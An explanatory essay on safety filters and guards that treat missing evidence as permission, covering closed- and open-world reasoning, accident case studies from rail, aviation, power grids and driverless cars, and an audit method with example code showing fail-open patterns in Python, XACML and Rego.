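# Safety filters that treat missing evidence as permission, and open-world alternatives

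## What a safety filter concludes when it finds nothing

A safety filter checks each action a system proposes and allows, changes or blocks it. Engineers place filters between a robot's planner and its motors, or between a software agent and the servers it can change. A filter made of rules or a classifier is often called a guard. A filter has no direct access to the world, so it relies on a detector, such as a sensor, a classifier or a database query, for evidence of hazards, and the detector usually supplies none.

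When a safety filter finds no hazard, it still has to allow or block the pending action. Many filters treat the lack of a finding as permission and allow it. This works as long as the detector would have reported a hazard if one had existed. It fails when the sensor is blind, the relevant database field is empty, or no rule covers the type of danger. In all these cases, the filter gives the same output as it would if the action were safe.

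### The chain from world to action

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan checker for household robots. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, processes the scene in three passes. It lists the objects, examines a cropped image of each one for properties such as heat or material, and works out how the objects relate to one another. A reasoning program then applies written safety rules to this description. For example, if a pot is metal and the microwave is on, a rule about sparks applies, and the checker sends the plan back with the reason.

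Information can go missing at any step. The first pass may miss the pot. The second may find the pot but leave its material blank. Or the camera and the model may both work correctly, but the rule book has no rule about microwaves. Rules are easy to leave out. When Wu and colleagues drew up safety rules from a broad set of documents, they found that existing safety benchmarks had gaps in their coverage of chemical and food hazards.

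The evidence available to a filter can show a hazard (a metal pot), show that the hazard is absent (a clear view of a glass pot), or show neither (a pot whose material is left blank). A filter with only two verdicts has to treat the blank as either safe or unsafe, and its designer may never have noticed making that choice. The checker for household robots can return safe, unsafe or unknown. When the verdict is unknown, it asks the user a question, adds the answer to its description of the room and checks the plan again.

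*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people may justifiably rely on an AI system, explains more exactly where "unknown" comes from. A guard receives an observation that several different worlds could have produced. The paper defines a sound guard as one that accepts an observation only if the action would be acceptable in every one of those worlds. If the action is acceptable in some and not in others, the sound guard refuses, so a refusal need not mean that the action is dangerous in the actual world. The paper also proves that adding worlds to the list of possibilities can only remove permissions, never add them. A designer who never lists "the lens is covered" may therefore get a more permissive guard, and nothing in the guard's behaviour will reveal the omission.

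### The railway crossing

The standard illustration is a school bus at a railway crossing. The example comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and first appeared in print in 1990, according to Schweimeier and Schroeder (2003), in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*. The bus may cross if no train is approaching. A programmer can write that condition in two ways:

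- Cross if you know of no train.
- Cross if you know that there is no train.

In conversation, the two sentences seem to mean the same thing. If the driver's only evidence is what a lookout beside the track reports, the rules agree as long as the lookout can see. Under both, the bus stays where it is if the lookout sees a train and may cross if the lookout sees a long stretch of empty track. The rules differ when the lookout is blindfolded. No report of a train arrives, so the driver knows of no train and the bus crosses under the first rule, but under the second it waits because nobody has established that the track is clear.

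Schweimeier and Schroeder call the first rule dangerous for this reason, though their example uses a blocked view instead of the blindfold. Arias, Carro and colleagues make the same point with sensors in *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021). The driver has no evidence of a train when no train is coming, but also when the sensors are faulty and send no signal.

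The first rule permits every crossing that the second permits, because a driver who knows that there is no train also knows of none. The rules differ only when the evidence doesn't show whether there is a train, in which case only the first permits a crossing. Tests with working lookouts and good visibility will therefore never reveal the difference, however many crossings they include.

The second rule is safe when the driver is blindfolded, but it gives the driver no action to take. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (Slota, Baláž and Leite, 2014) uses a three-rule version from earlier work by Leite. The driver crosses if there is evidence that the track is clear, waits if there is evidence of a train, and listens if there is evidence of neither.

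| What the lookout's report shows | "Cross if you know of no train" | "Cross if you know that there is no train" | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train is coming | Stay | Stay | Wait |
| The track is clear | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| Neither (blindfold) | Cross | Stay | Listen |

Listening gives the driver a second way to detect a train, and the blindfold does not affect it. Guidance for real bus drivers works the same way. Operation Lifesaver (2021), a rail-safety organisation, tells drivers to turn off radios and fans, ask the students for quiet, open the window and the door, look both ways twice, and not cross if something obstructs the view. *10.4 Railroad-highway Crossings*, in the driver manual from the Georgia Department of Driver Services in the United States, is worded more strictly and requires a bus driver to see far enough down the track to know "for certain" that no train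 is approaching.

After a train goes by, the right update removes "train" from the record without adding "no train". Slota and colleagues explain that adding "no train" would make the rule for crossing apply at once, even though a second train might be on its way. With neither entry in the record, the driver goes back to listening. Similarly, if two sensors contradicted each other and a technician finds that the one that reported a train was faulty, its report should be removed from the record, but the repair itself is not evidence that the track is clear.

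The other complication is that the strict rule requires the driver to know that there is no train, and nobody can perceive a missing train. People infer it from having looked and seen nothing. Schweimeier and Schroeder write this inference into their program as a separate rule: there is known to be no train if there is no evidence of one and the driver is wearing glasses. Wearing glasses is too weak a condition for treating a lack of evidence as evidence of a clear track, since a driver wearing them behind a fogged windscreen satisfies it and crosses. A usable condition would have to cover the view, the distance and the time since the last look. Even the strict rule is therefore only as reliable as the conditions for inferring that the track is clear.

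### Closed world, open world and local closure

Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if the record doesn't contain it and no rule derives it from the record. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement is unknown unless something in the record rules it out. Under local closure, which lies between the two, missing facts count as false only where someone has declared the data complete, and stay unknown everywhere else. That declaration can cover particular places, times or predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is authorised" or "connects Vancouver with Toulouse".

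The word "not" likewise has two meanings. Default negation, also called negation as failure, means the system could not show that a statement is true. Strong negation means the system has shown that the statement is false. "Cross if you know of no train" uses default negation, and "cross if you know that there is no train" uses strong negation.

The closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a database as false, is sensible for many records. The logician Raymond Reiter introduced the term in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), using an airline's database as an example. If a search finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the searcher concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. The conclusion is reliable because the airline that fills the database also runs the flights.

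The closed-world assumption also keeps records short. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a list of four pairings of who teaches whom. Listing who does not teach whom would take another eight entries, and in larger records the negative facts outnumber the positive ones by far more. The list pairs only two of the teachers with student B, but an open-world reader cannot conclude that either of the others does *not* teach B. Reiter warned that leaving the negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", so the convention would be inappropriate if the school did not know whether one of the teachers had a certain student. He thought that most applications met this requirement. That is a fair judgement for flights and stock lists, but a robot's camera does not come close to providing total knowledge of its surroundings.

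A single timetable can call for both readings. Public transport agencies can publish their services in the General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS) format. A rider who finds no 9:40 bus in such a timetable reasonably concludes that there isn't one. But an empty field for wheelchair access gives riders no accessibility information. In the sample data in GTFS's *Accessibility*, a 1 in this field marks a vehicle that can take at least one wheelchair, and a 2 marks one that cannot. According to GTFS's *Pathways and Physical accessibility*, agencies should fill in the field even when the answer is no. Read this way, the timetable is closed for departures and open for wheelchair access, an example of local closure.

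### Closing "is authorised" and closing "is hazardous"

Under the closed-world assumption, a filter treats any fact missing from its record as false. This makes the filter cautious when a rule needs the fact to be true before it allows an action, and reckless when the rule needs the fact to be false.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test cases for language models that work from incomplete records, includes a request to deploy a piece of software called Service F. A service may go into production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that Service F passed its unit tests but contains nothing about approval. The test can be read under three assumptions, none of which permits deployment. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown, and the right action is to ask for the missing information. Under the closed-world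 assumption, the service has no approval, so the answer is to deny the request. Under local closure, the answer depends on which parts of the record its keepers have declared complete.

Belardinelli and colleagues' vocabulary for this case also includes incident notes, which their rule does not use. Suppose an engineering team instead writes a rule that a service may go into production if it passed its unit tests and has no incident note. The same record contains nothing about incident notes either. The open-world reader again asks for the missing information. The closed-world reader concludes that no incident note exists and approves the service.

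| Service F may deploy if it passed its tests and... | The record is silent on | Closed-world reading | Open-world reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has approval | approval | No approval exists: deny | Unknown: ask |
| it has no incident note | incident notes | No incident note exists: approve | Unknown: ask |

Both rows have the same service, record and assumption. Missing data leads to a denial when the filter treats "is authorised" as false by default, but to a permission when it treats "is hazardous" as false by default.

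A predicate's name does not always show whether assuming it false by default is cautious or dangerous. *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, describes a house's wiring and uses two defaults to save the user typing. Any switch that the user has not reported as up counts as down, and any circuit breaker that the user has not reported as broken counts as working. Suppose an electrician wants to know whether a wire is safe to touch. The default on breakers is cautious, because a working breaker passes current and so the wire behind it counts as live. The default on switches is dangerous, even though "up" does not sound like a hazard. One wire carries current only when a certain switch is up, so if nobody has mentioned the switch, the program concludes that the wire is dead and the electrician can touch it. Someone who reviews a filter therefore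 has to follow each default through the rules to the resulting action.

A missing entry is also good evidence of a missing approval, because in many organisations an approval exists only once somebody records it. It is weaker evidence that there is no hazard, since hazards exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A filter that treats unrecorded approvals as absent may deny a legitimate request, for example when a manager approves a deployment by telephone and forgets the form. But the engineer who made the request will complain, and someone will fix the record. When a filter allows a deployment because nobody entered the incident note, the mistake is harder to notice, because the deployment looks like any other until the fault comes back.

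### Failing open and failing closed

Filters also break down, such as when a server times out or a sensor loses power. A filter fails open if it allows actions when it or its evidence is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks them.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, includes failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-636*, covers any product that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to it. For example, a network switch normally uses an internal table to send each message only to its intended connection. If an attacker floods the table, the switch may start to broadcast every message to everyone, including eavesdroppers. MITRE says designers usually end up with such behaviour because they want the product to keep functioning and to save on administration and support. At the least, it gives administrators a false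 sense of security.

Failing closed doesn't always prevent harm either. The US standards institute NIST defines *fail safe* and *fail secure* separately in its glossary. A fail-safe system prevents damage to life, property and data when something fails, though security may suffer, while a fail-secure system keeps its secure state, though damage may follow. Operation Lifesaver tells drivers who have started to cross the rails to keep going without stopping. A filter that failed closed by braking whenever the lookout's signal dropped out could leave the bus standing on the rails.

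A fail-closed setting also covers only the failures that the filter detects. A query to an incident table that nobody has filled in returns zero rows and no error message. A filter that blocks every action during an outage can therefore still approve the deployment of Service F when all its components are working, because it found no incident note.

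## Accidents in which a missed detection became permission

Mistakes like the approval of Service F have contributed to several serious accidents in which a detector gave no sign of a hazard and the machine or its operators carried on as if there were none.

For each accident, this section covers what was there, what the detector reported, which rule used that report, what the rule then allowed, and what evidence could have shown that the detector was blind. The last item matters most to someone building a filter. Such evidence existed in most of these accidents, and in some an engineer or a computer had already collected it.

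Detectors can fall silent in several ways:

- **Blind sensor:** the sensor covers the right place but does not register the hazard.
- **Dead channel:** the message that should carry the evidence never arrives.
- **No known class:** the sensor registers an object, but the software has no category or expected behaviour that fits it.
- **Dropped track:** the software follows an object for a while and then loses it, although the object is still there.

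### A blind sensor on the Washington Metro

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

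The Metro divides its track into electrically separate blocks up to 1,565 feet long. Equipment beside the track sends a signal through the rails of each block to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver, so the system treats a missing signal as a train. A broken wire therefore makes an empty block look occupied, and trains stop unnecessarily. This follows the strict rule from the railway crossing, under which a train may go ahead only if the system has evidence that the track is clear.

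At Fort Totten that evidence was false because an electronic fault, called parasitic oscillation, produced a stray signal that resembled the one for an empty block. The system therefore treated the block where train 214 had stopped as vacant. Train 112 was approaching from behind under automatic control. Its speed command fell from 55 mph to 0 at 4:56:41 and returned to 55 mph 39 seconds later. A passenger remembered a brief stop, after which the train accelerated to what felt like top speed. The collision cut power to the track 48 seconds after the command returned. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed down.

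A fail-safe feature had helped to put train 214 in danger. The system sends speed commands only to blocks that it counts as occupied, and a train that receives no command defaults to 0 mph. That default protects a train that loses contact with the equipment beside the track, but here it stopped train 214 where the system could not detect it. The driver took the zero on his console to mean that he was waiting for train 110, which was at the platform ahead. The console showed the same zero for a command to stop behind another train and for no command at all. In a later letter, the NTSB explained that the system should have sent both trains commands that kept them a safe distance from the train in front.

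The control centre's computer could detect blind blocks. It followed each train along the line and raised an alarm if the train seemed to vanish, or if a block in the middle of a train showed as vacant. But it raised about 3,000 of these alarms a week, or one every three to four minutes, and about 5,000 a week for the opposite fault, so a controller who investigated every alarm would have had little time for other work. Roughly 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms of both kinds. The computer also deleted any "minor" alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds.

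Technicians can test a track circuit by laying an electrical connection across the rails to imitate a train's wheels, then checking whether the block registers as occupied. After two near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, the Metro introduced an enhanced version of this test. The NTSB later found the same stray signals in the Rosslyn equipment, and archived data showed that the problem there dated to at least 1988. None of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about the enhanced test. If crews had used it after recent work on the track near Fort Totten, they would have found that the circuit there was not detecting trains.

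The Metro's engineers had built the strict rule into their filter, but they failed to check whether the "clear" signal would disappear when a train was present.

### Dead channels in the air and on the grid

On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 of the Brazilian airline Gol and an Embraer Legacy business jet collided at 37,000 feet over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the 737. FlightGlobal reported that the Legacy, on its delivery flight, made an emergency landing with damage to its left winglet and tail.

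Aircraft of this kind carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies from their transponders to calculate whether a collision is likely. If so, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS can't detect an aircraft that doesn't reply, so it gives no warning and the pilots keep to their assigned altitude.

The Legacy's transponder had gone into standby. AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) reports that this also disabled the Legacy's own TCAS, so neither crew could get a warning. Even if the 737's equipment was working perfectly, it could not have alerted its pilots to the approaching jet. Both the Brazilian investigators and the Americans who disagreed with some of their conclusions thought the Legacy's pilots had probably switched off the transponder by accident. It began transmitting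 again three minutes after the collision.

The pilots had several chances to notice that TCAS was off. A text message appeared on their screens, but without a sound, and the NTSB later recommended a more conspicuous warning. AIN reported that the transponder went into standby while both pilots were busy with fuel calculations.

The Legacy had also lost radio contact with controllers. According to a timeline on Code7700, a website for pilots, the plane passed a point twenty minutes before the collision where controllers would have told it to climb to 38,000 feet, had they been in contact. Pilots with more experience in South America might have concluded from the missing instruction that they had lost contact, and entered the transponder code for a radio failure. They would then have seen that the transponder was in standby. The co-pilot began trying to restore contact only eight minutes before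 the collision. A message that should arrive at a known time is a useful check on a channel, because its absence shows that something is wrong.

The air traffic controllers' display had a field for each aircraft's cleared altitude, but the field could change without a new clearance. When the Legacy turned at Brasília, the field switched to the altitude in the flight plan, although the controllers had cleared the jet to fly at 37,000 feet and had not told it to descend. According to Flying, the NTSB objected that the new value did not reflect the actual clearance. An empty field might have prompted a controller to ask the pilots for their altitude, but the planned value made it seem that the altitude was already known.

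A failed alarm system also contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which spread from Ohio to much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. Control-room staff at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on the system to alert them to faults on the grid. BTW Media, drawing on the official chronology, reports that the alarm and logging functions failed at about 14:14. The first 345-kilovolt line to fail after touching a tree did so at 15:05:41. For most of the 51 minutes in between, a working system would have shown roughly the same quiet screen, but the screen stayed quiet when the lines began to fail.

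In practice, the operators treated a silent alarm system as a sign of a healthy grid, though no engineer had written such a rule. They acted when an alarm appeared and otherwise left the grid as it was, so they kept supplying customers as usual while the remaining lines took on more and more load. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system".

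FirstEnergy's staff could have learned from other people that their alarms had failed. At 14:32, a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected and come back. FirstEnergy's alarm system had shown nothing about this event, so the call was a reason to check whether the system was working.

Another information channel had failed at the regional grid operator, where a technician had not properly restored a piece of equipment after servicing it. The equipment normally updated its data every five minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes the investigators: "Thinking the system had been successfully restored, the analyst went to lunch." A clock showing the age of the newest data would have exposed the mistake within minutes if someone had been there to see it.

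### A pedestrian who fitted no class

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. Unlike the detectors in the Metro and Brazil accidents, which never registered the hazard, the car's detector registered her more than five seconds before the collision.

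According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then briefly classified her as a bicycle before changing again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design had no provision for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

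The changes of class did more damage than any single wrong label. The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but whenever the class changed, it ignored the positions recorded under the old class. With no earlier positions to use, it treated Herzberg as standing still. At other moments it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car would. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, so the car kept its speed.

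By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had calculated that the woman was in the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car sounded a warning and began to slow down. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It relied on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, to deal with whatever the software missed.

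Uber's classifier labelled the same object as a vehicle, as something else and as a bicycle within a few seconds, which showed that it could not identify the object. The recorded positions, had the software kept them together, would have shown the object moving steadily towards the car's lane. A filter can use such positions to predict that an object will be in the car's way without identifying it. But Uber's software made its prediction of movement depend on the label, so uncertainty about the label also removed the evidence of movement.

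### A person lost from view beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Their findings, released in January 2024, are more detailed than most public accounts of a driverless car's software, though Cruise paid for them. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane and pull over after such an impact. The software's description of the scene no longer included a person, so nothing in it prevented the manoeuvre.

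A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A simpler warning sign was that the software had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of the car before the collision and had no location for her afterward. It should have recorded her position as "unknown", with the area under the car as an obvious possibility. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

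The car moved because of a safety rule. Pulling over after a minor crash is usually wise, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But following the rule safely required evidence that the car could move without hurting anyone, and the software treated losing track of the pedestrian as that evidence.

### The Waymo school-bus cases

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, have repeatedly failed to do so. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether an earlier software fix had worked.

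The documented incidents involved faulty rules, mistakes by remote staff and possibly missed detections. A defect in the rules led to the earlier fix. In January 2026, a remote worker's mistake let a car pass a bus. Waymo blamed a blocked view for the incident that first drew the regulator's attention. The causes of the later incidents have not been established.

The first incident happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, near students who were getting off. *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* reported Waymo's statement that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. A blind sensor would only partly explain the incident,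 because the car also passed the arm that extends from the front of the bus to keep children away from it, and then the stop arm itself.

Waymo gave a different cause for the defect it reported to the regulator in December 2025. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The cars had detected the buses, but the rule against holding them up overrode the rule for protecting the children around them. The fix reversed that priority. Waymo reported that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout, and that no collisions occurred.

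Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. The Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the new software, but that cannot explain incidents after 17 November.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus during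 the same stop.

Until the worker answered, the car had stopped, asked a person and waited, as the household-robot checker does with an unknown. It then treated one mistaken word as proof that the road was clear, although the stop arms were still out. A filter that asks for help therefore needs an estimate of how often the helper is wrong, just as it needs one for a sensor.

The review that began in November 2026 covers incidents whose causes are uncertain. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, and the agency has not yet determined why, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received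 no citations since March. These later cases may involve the old rule, a new one, the sensors or more mistakes by remote staff, so they do not yet support conclusions about missed detections.

### What accident reports leave out

After a collision, investigators can easily pick the one relevant alarm out of thousands, or see that a missing radio call was important, because they know the outcome. The controllers in Washington had to judge each alarm without that knowledge, and most of the alarms they had seen before had not preceded an accident. Evidence that a detector is failing to detect something helps only if people can distinguish it from routine events.

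Serious accidents also have several causes, and investigators can disagree about which ones matter. Brazil's investigators named the pilots' and controllers' loss of awareness among several factors in the collision over Brazil, according to AeroSafety World (2009). The NTSB instead emphasized air traffic control, arguing that controllers had cleared the two aircraft to fly in opposite directions on the same airway at the same altitude, FlightGlobal reported. On that view, the loss of the transponder signal removed the last protection against the controllers' mistake.

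The official inquiries into the other accidents also looked beyond a single technical cause. For Fort Totten, the NTSB named the faulty circuit and the neglected test as the probable cause, and added six contributing factors, including weak oversight and the Metro's lack of a safety culture. For Tempe, it gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing factor. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which set reliability standards for the North American grid, refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions of the people and organisations responsible. A missed detection can still have been one link in the chain, but a better filter might not have been enough to prevent the accident, and other measures could usually have prevented it too.

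The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody counts how often a system was right to report nothing. The same kinds of track circuit, transponder and alarm screen gave correct information on countless ordinary days that no agency wrote up. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in late 2025, but mileage does not show how often a car met a stopped school bus and waited. Without such a count, a miss rate cannot be calculated. Accident reports also leave out some of the misses. The Rosslyn circuit had been faulty for at least 17 years before two trains came close enough to a collision for anyone to investigate. Stopping a car because of uncertainty creates other hazards, and these also rarely lead to a full investigation.

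Accident reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure can happen and of how it unfolds, but not of how often it happens or whether a stricter filter would do more good than harm.

| What was there | What the detector reported | Rule that used the report | What followed | What could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fort Totten, 2009:** a stopped train | "Vacant" (blind sensor) | Proceed if the track ahead is vacant | Train 112 accelerated towards it | A test with a simulated train; alarms about vanishing trains |
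| **Brazil, 2006:** an oncoming jet | No reply from its transponder (dead channel) | Keep to the assigned altitude unless warned | Both aircraft flew on | The "TCAS off" message; the missing radio call |
| **Blackout, 2003:** failing power lines | No alarms (dead channel) | Act when an alarm appears | Operators kept supplying all customers | The neighbouring company's phone call |
| **Tempe, 2018:** a woman pushing a bicycle | An object whose class kept changing (no known class) | Predict movement from positions under the current class | The car kept its speed | The changes of class; her recorded positions |
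| **San Francisco, 2023:** a woman under the car | A side impact and no person (dropped track) | Pull over after a side impact | The car dragged her | The side camera; her sudden disappearance |
| **Waymo recall, 2025:** stopped school buses | The buses, correctly | Avoid holding up priority vehicles | Cars drove on | Not a detection failure |
| **Austin, January 2026:** a bus with its stop arms out | Uncertain, then "No" from remote staff | Proceed if the signals are inactive | The car passed the bus | A second look at the stop arms |

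## Finding the rules that let an action through when data are missing

Cruise's rule for pulling over after a side impact did not require evidence that nobody was under the car. A reviewer can find rules like this before an accident by checking what each rule does when its data are missing.

### How to audit a rule set

The audit starts from the permissions, because a reviewer who reads only the prohibitions will overlook the cases in which none of them applies.

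1. List every route to a permission. Include the default when no rule matches, the error handlers, and any setting that makes the filter skip a rule.
2. For each route, write down everything it depends on: data fields, sensor readings, timestamps, settings and the rule file itself.
3. For each of these inputs, work out what the code does if the input is absent, empty, out of date, in an unfamiliar format or replaced by an error.
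4. Follow the result through to the action. A rule that quietly fails is harmless if it would have granted something, and dangerous if it would have blocked something.
5. Wherever a missing input turns a denial into a permission, repair the rule or write down who guarantees that the input is complete.

### Six patterns to look for

The simplest pattern is default negation on a hazard, as in the rule that lets the bus cross if the driver knows of no train. In the programming language Python, it can look like an ordinary comparison:

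```python
if record.get("environment") != "production":
    permit()
```

If the record has no environment field, `get` returns `None`, which differs from "production", so the filter permits the action. A search for "not" would miss this line, so reviewers should also search for "unless", "except" and "!=".

A requirement of the form "whenever a hazard is reported, stop" holds trivially if nothing is reported. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

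```python
ok = all(report.stopped for report in hazard_reports)
# True if the list is empty
```

A monitor that checked whether Uber's car braked for every pedestrian it reported would have found no violation in the Tempe crash, because the software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) makes a related distinction for monitors of AI agents, between finding that a run has not yet broken a requirement and finding that it satisfies the requirement. The fix is to add a requirement for the detector itself, for example that a valid reading of the lane ahead arrived within the last half-second.

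Blocklists often come with a default of "allow":

```python
if path in BLOCKED_PATHS:
    deny()
else:
    permit()
```

A blocklist permits anything its author did not foresee, and it also permits a foreseen item written in an unexpected way. The standards body OASIS gives web addresses as an example. Many servers accept a percent sign and a code in place of a letter, and the sequence "/../" makes it possible to write the same location in several ways. A blocklist that compares exact text will miss these variants.

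In the fourth pattern, a prohibition needs a missing field, raises an error and drops out:

```python
for rule in prohibitions:
    try:
        if rule(request):
            return "deny"
    except MissingField:
        continue
return "permit"
```

The loop treats a prohibition it could not check like one that does not apply. The programmer may have written it this way to stop one faulty rule from bringing down the whole service.

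A timeout or an unreadable answer can also come back as "safe":

```python
try:
    return classifier.check(action)
except (Timeout, ParseError):
    return "safe"
```

The rest of the program can't distinguish this "safe" from one based on evidence. The same mistake can occur in a single line of code. If a filter blocks an action only when a classifier's reply contains the word "unsafe", it allows the action when the reply is empty or cut off before that word. Software defects that lose a detector's result before it reaches the filter can have the same effect.

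The last pattern is a stale value that the filter reads as current:

```python
if cache["alarm"] == "clear":    # how old is this value?
    permit()
```

The condition should include the value's age, but age can be misleading. Ferrando discusses a time limit that a monitor measures in events received, such as requiring approval within the last six events. If an engineer filters out diagnostic events, the monitor counts fewer events since an old approval, so the approval looks more recent than it is. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, marks a monitor as out of step when events fail to reach it, so that it does not silently rely on old information.

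Any of these mistakes can also happen before the data reach the filter. If an import script writes "development" into every blank environment field, the filter receives what looks like a real value. Reviewers therefore need to trace each field back to the person or program that filled it in.

### One missing tag in four policy systems

Suppose a company has one rule that lets its engineers delete databases and another that blocks deletion if the database is tagged production. An engineer asks to delete the customer orders database. It is a production database, but nobody set its environment tag.

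Four widely used systems can express this policy. XACML and Cedar are languages for access-control rules. Rego is the language of a general-purpose rule engine called Open Policy Agent. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, can consult an outside service before it changes anything. If the company writes its rule in the most obvious way, all four let the deletion through:

| System | What happens to the blocking rule when the tag is missing | Result |
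|---|---|---|
| XACML | The rule matches nothing | Permit |
| Rego | "Not production" succeeds | Allow |
| Cedar | The rule raises an error, and the engine skips it | Allow |
| Kubernetes | The server never consults the outside service | The deletion goes ahead |

#### XACML

In XACML, one component evaluates the rules and an enforcement point carries out the decision. The evaluator returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no policy covers the request, or Indeterminate if it can't evaluate the policies. A deny-biased enforcement point allows an action only on Permit, while a permit-biased one also allows it on NotApplicable and Indeterminate. OASIS doesn't define what a third type, called base, does on those last two decisions.

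A deny-biased enforcement point does not protect the orders database, because the evaluator returns Permit. By default, XACML represents a missing attribute as an empty collection of values. Comparing that collection with "production" gives "false" instead of an error, so the blocking rule evaluates to NotApplicable. The rule for engineers still returns Permit. The company combines its rules with deny-overrides, under which a single Deny overrides any Permit, but no rule returns Deny, so the combined result is Permit.

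Setting the `MustBePresent` option to true for the tag fixes this. The blocking rule and the overall decision are then both Indeterminate, because the evaluator records that the failed rule could have produced a Deny. A deny-biased enforcement point now blocks the deletion, though a permit-biased one would still allow it. The evaluator can also name the missing attribute in its response, so the enforcement point can look up the tag and resubmit the request.

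A poorly chosen combining method can undo this repair. Despite its cautious name, "deny-unless-permit" returns Permit if any rule does, even if another rule returns Deny.

*Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), OASIS's draft successor to XACML 3.0, keeps the four decisions and, by default, still treats a missing attribute as an empty collection.

#### Rego

In Rego, the company might write:

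```rego
is_production if input.database.environment == "production"

allow if {
    input.action == "delete"
    not is_production
}
```

In Rego, an expression that reads a missing field is undefined, so `not` succeeds on it. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* uses this behaviour to deny any request without an email address. Whether `not` is safe therefore depends on whether the rule allows or denies requests.

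Nested function calls complicate `not` further. Suppose a rule allows an action if `not risky(lookup(input.user))`, and the request names no user. Under Rego's older behaviour, the lookup fails before `not` takes effect, so the rule fails and does not allow the action. The Open Policy Agent project regards this as a flaw and offers a fix, `import future.keywords.not`, which makes `not` succeed, so the rule allows the action.

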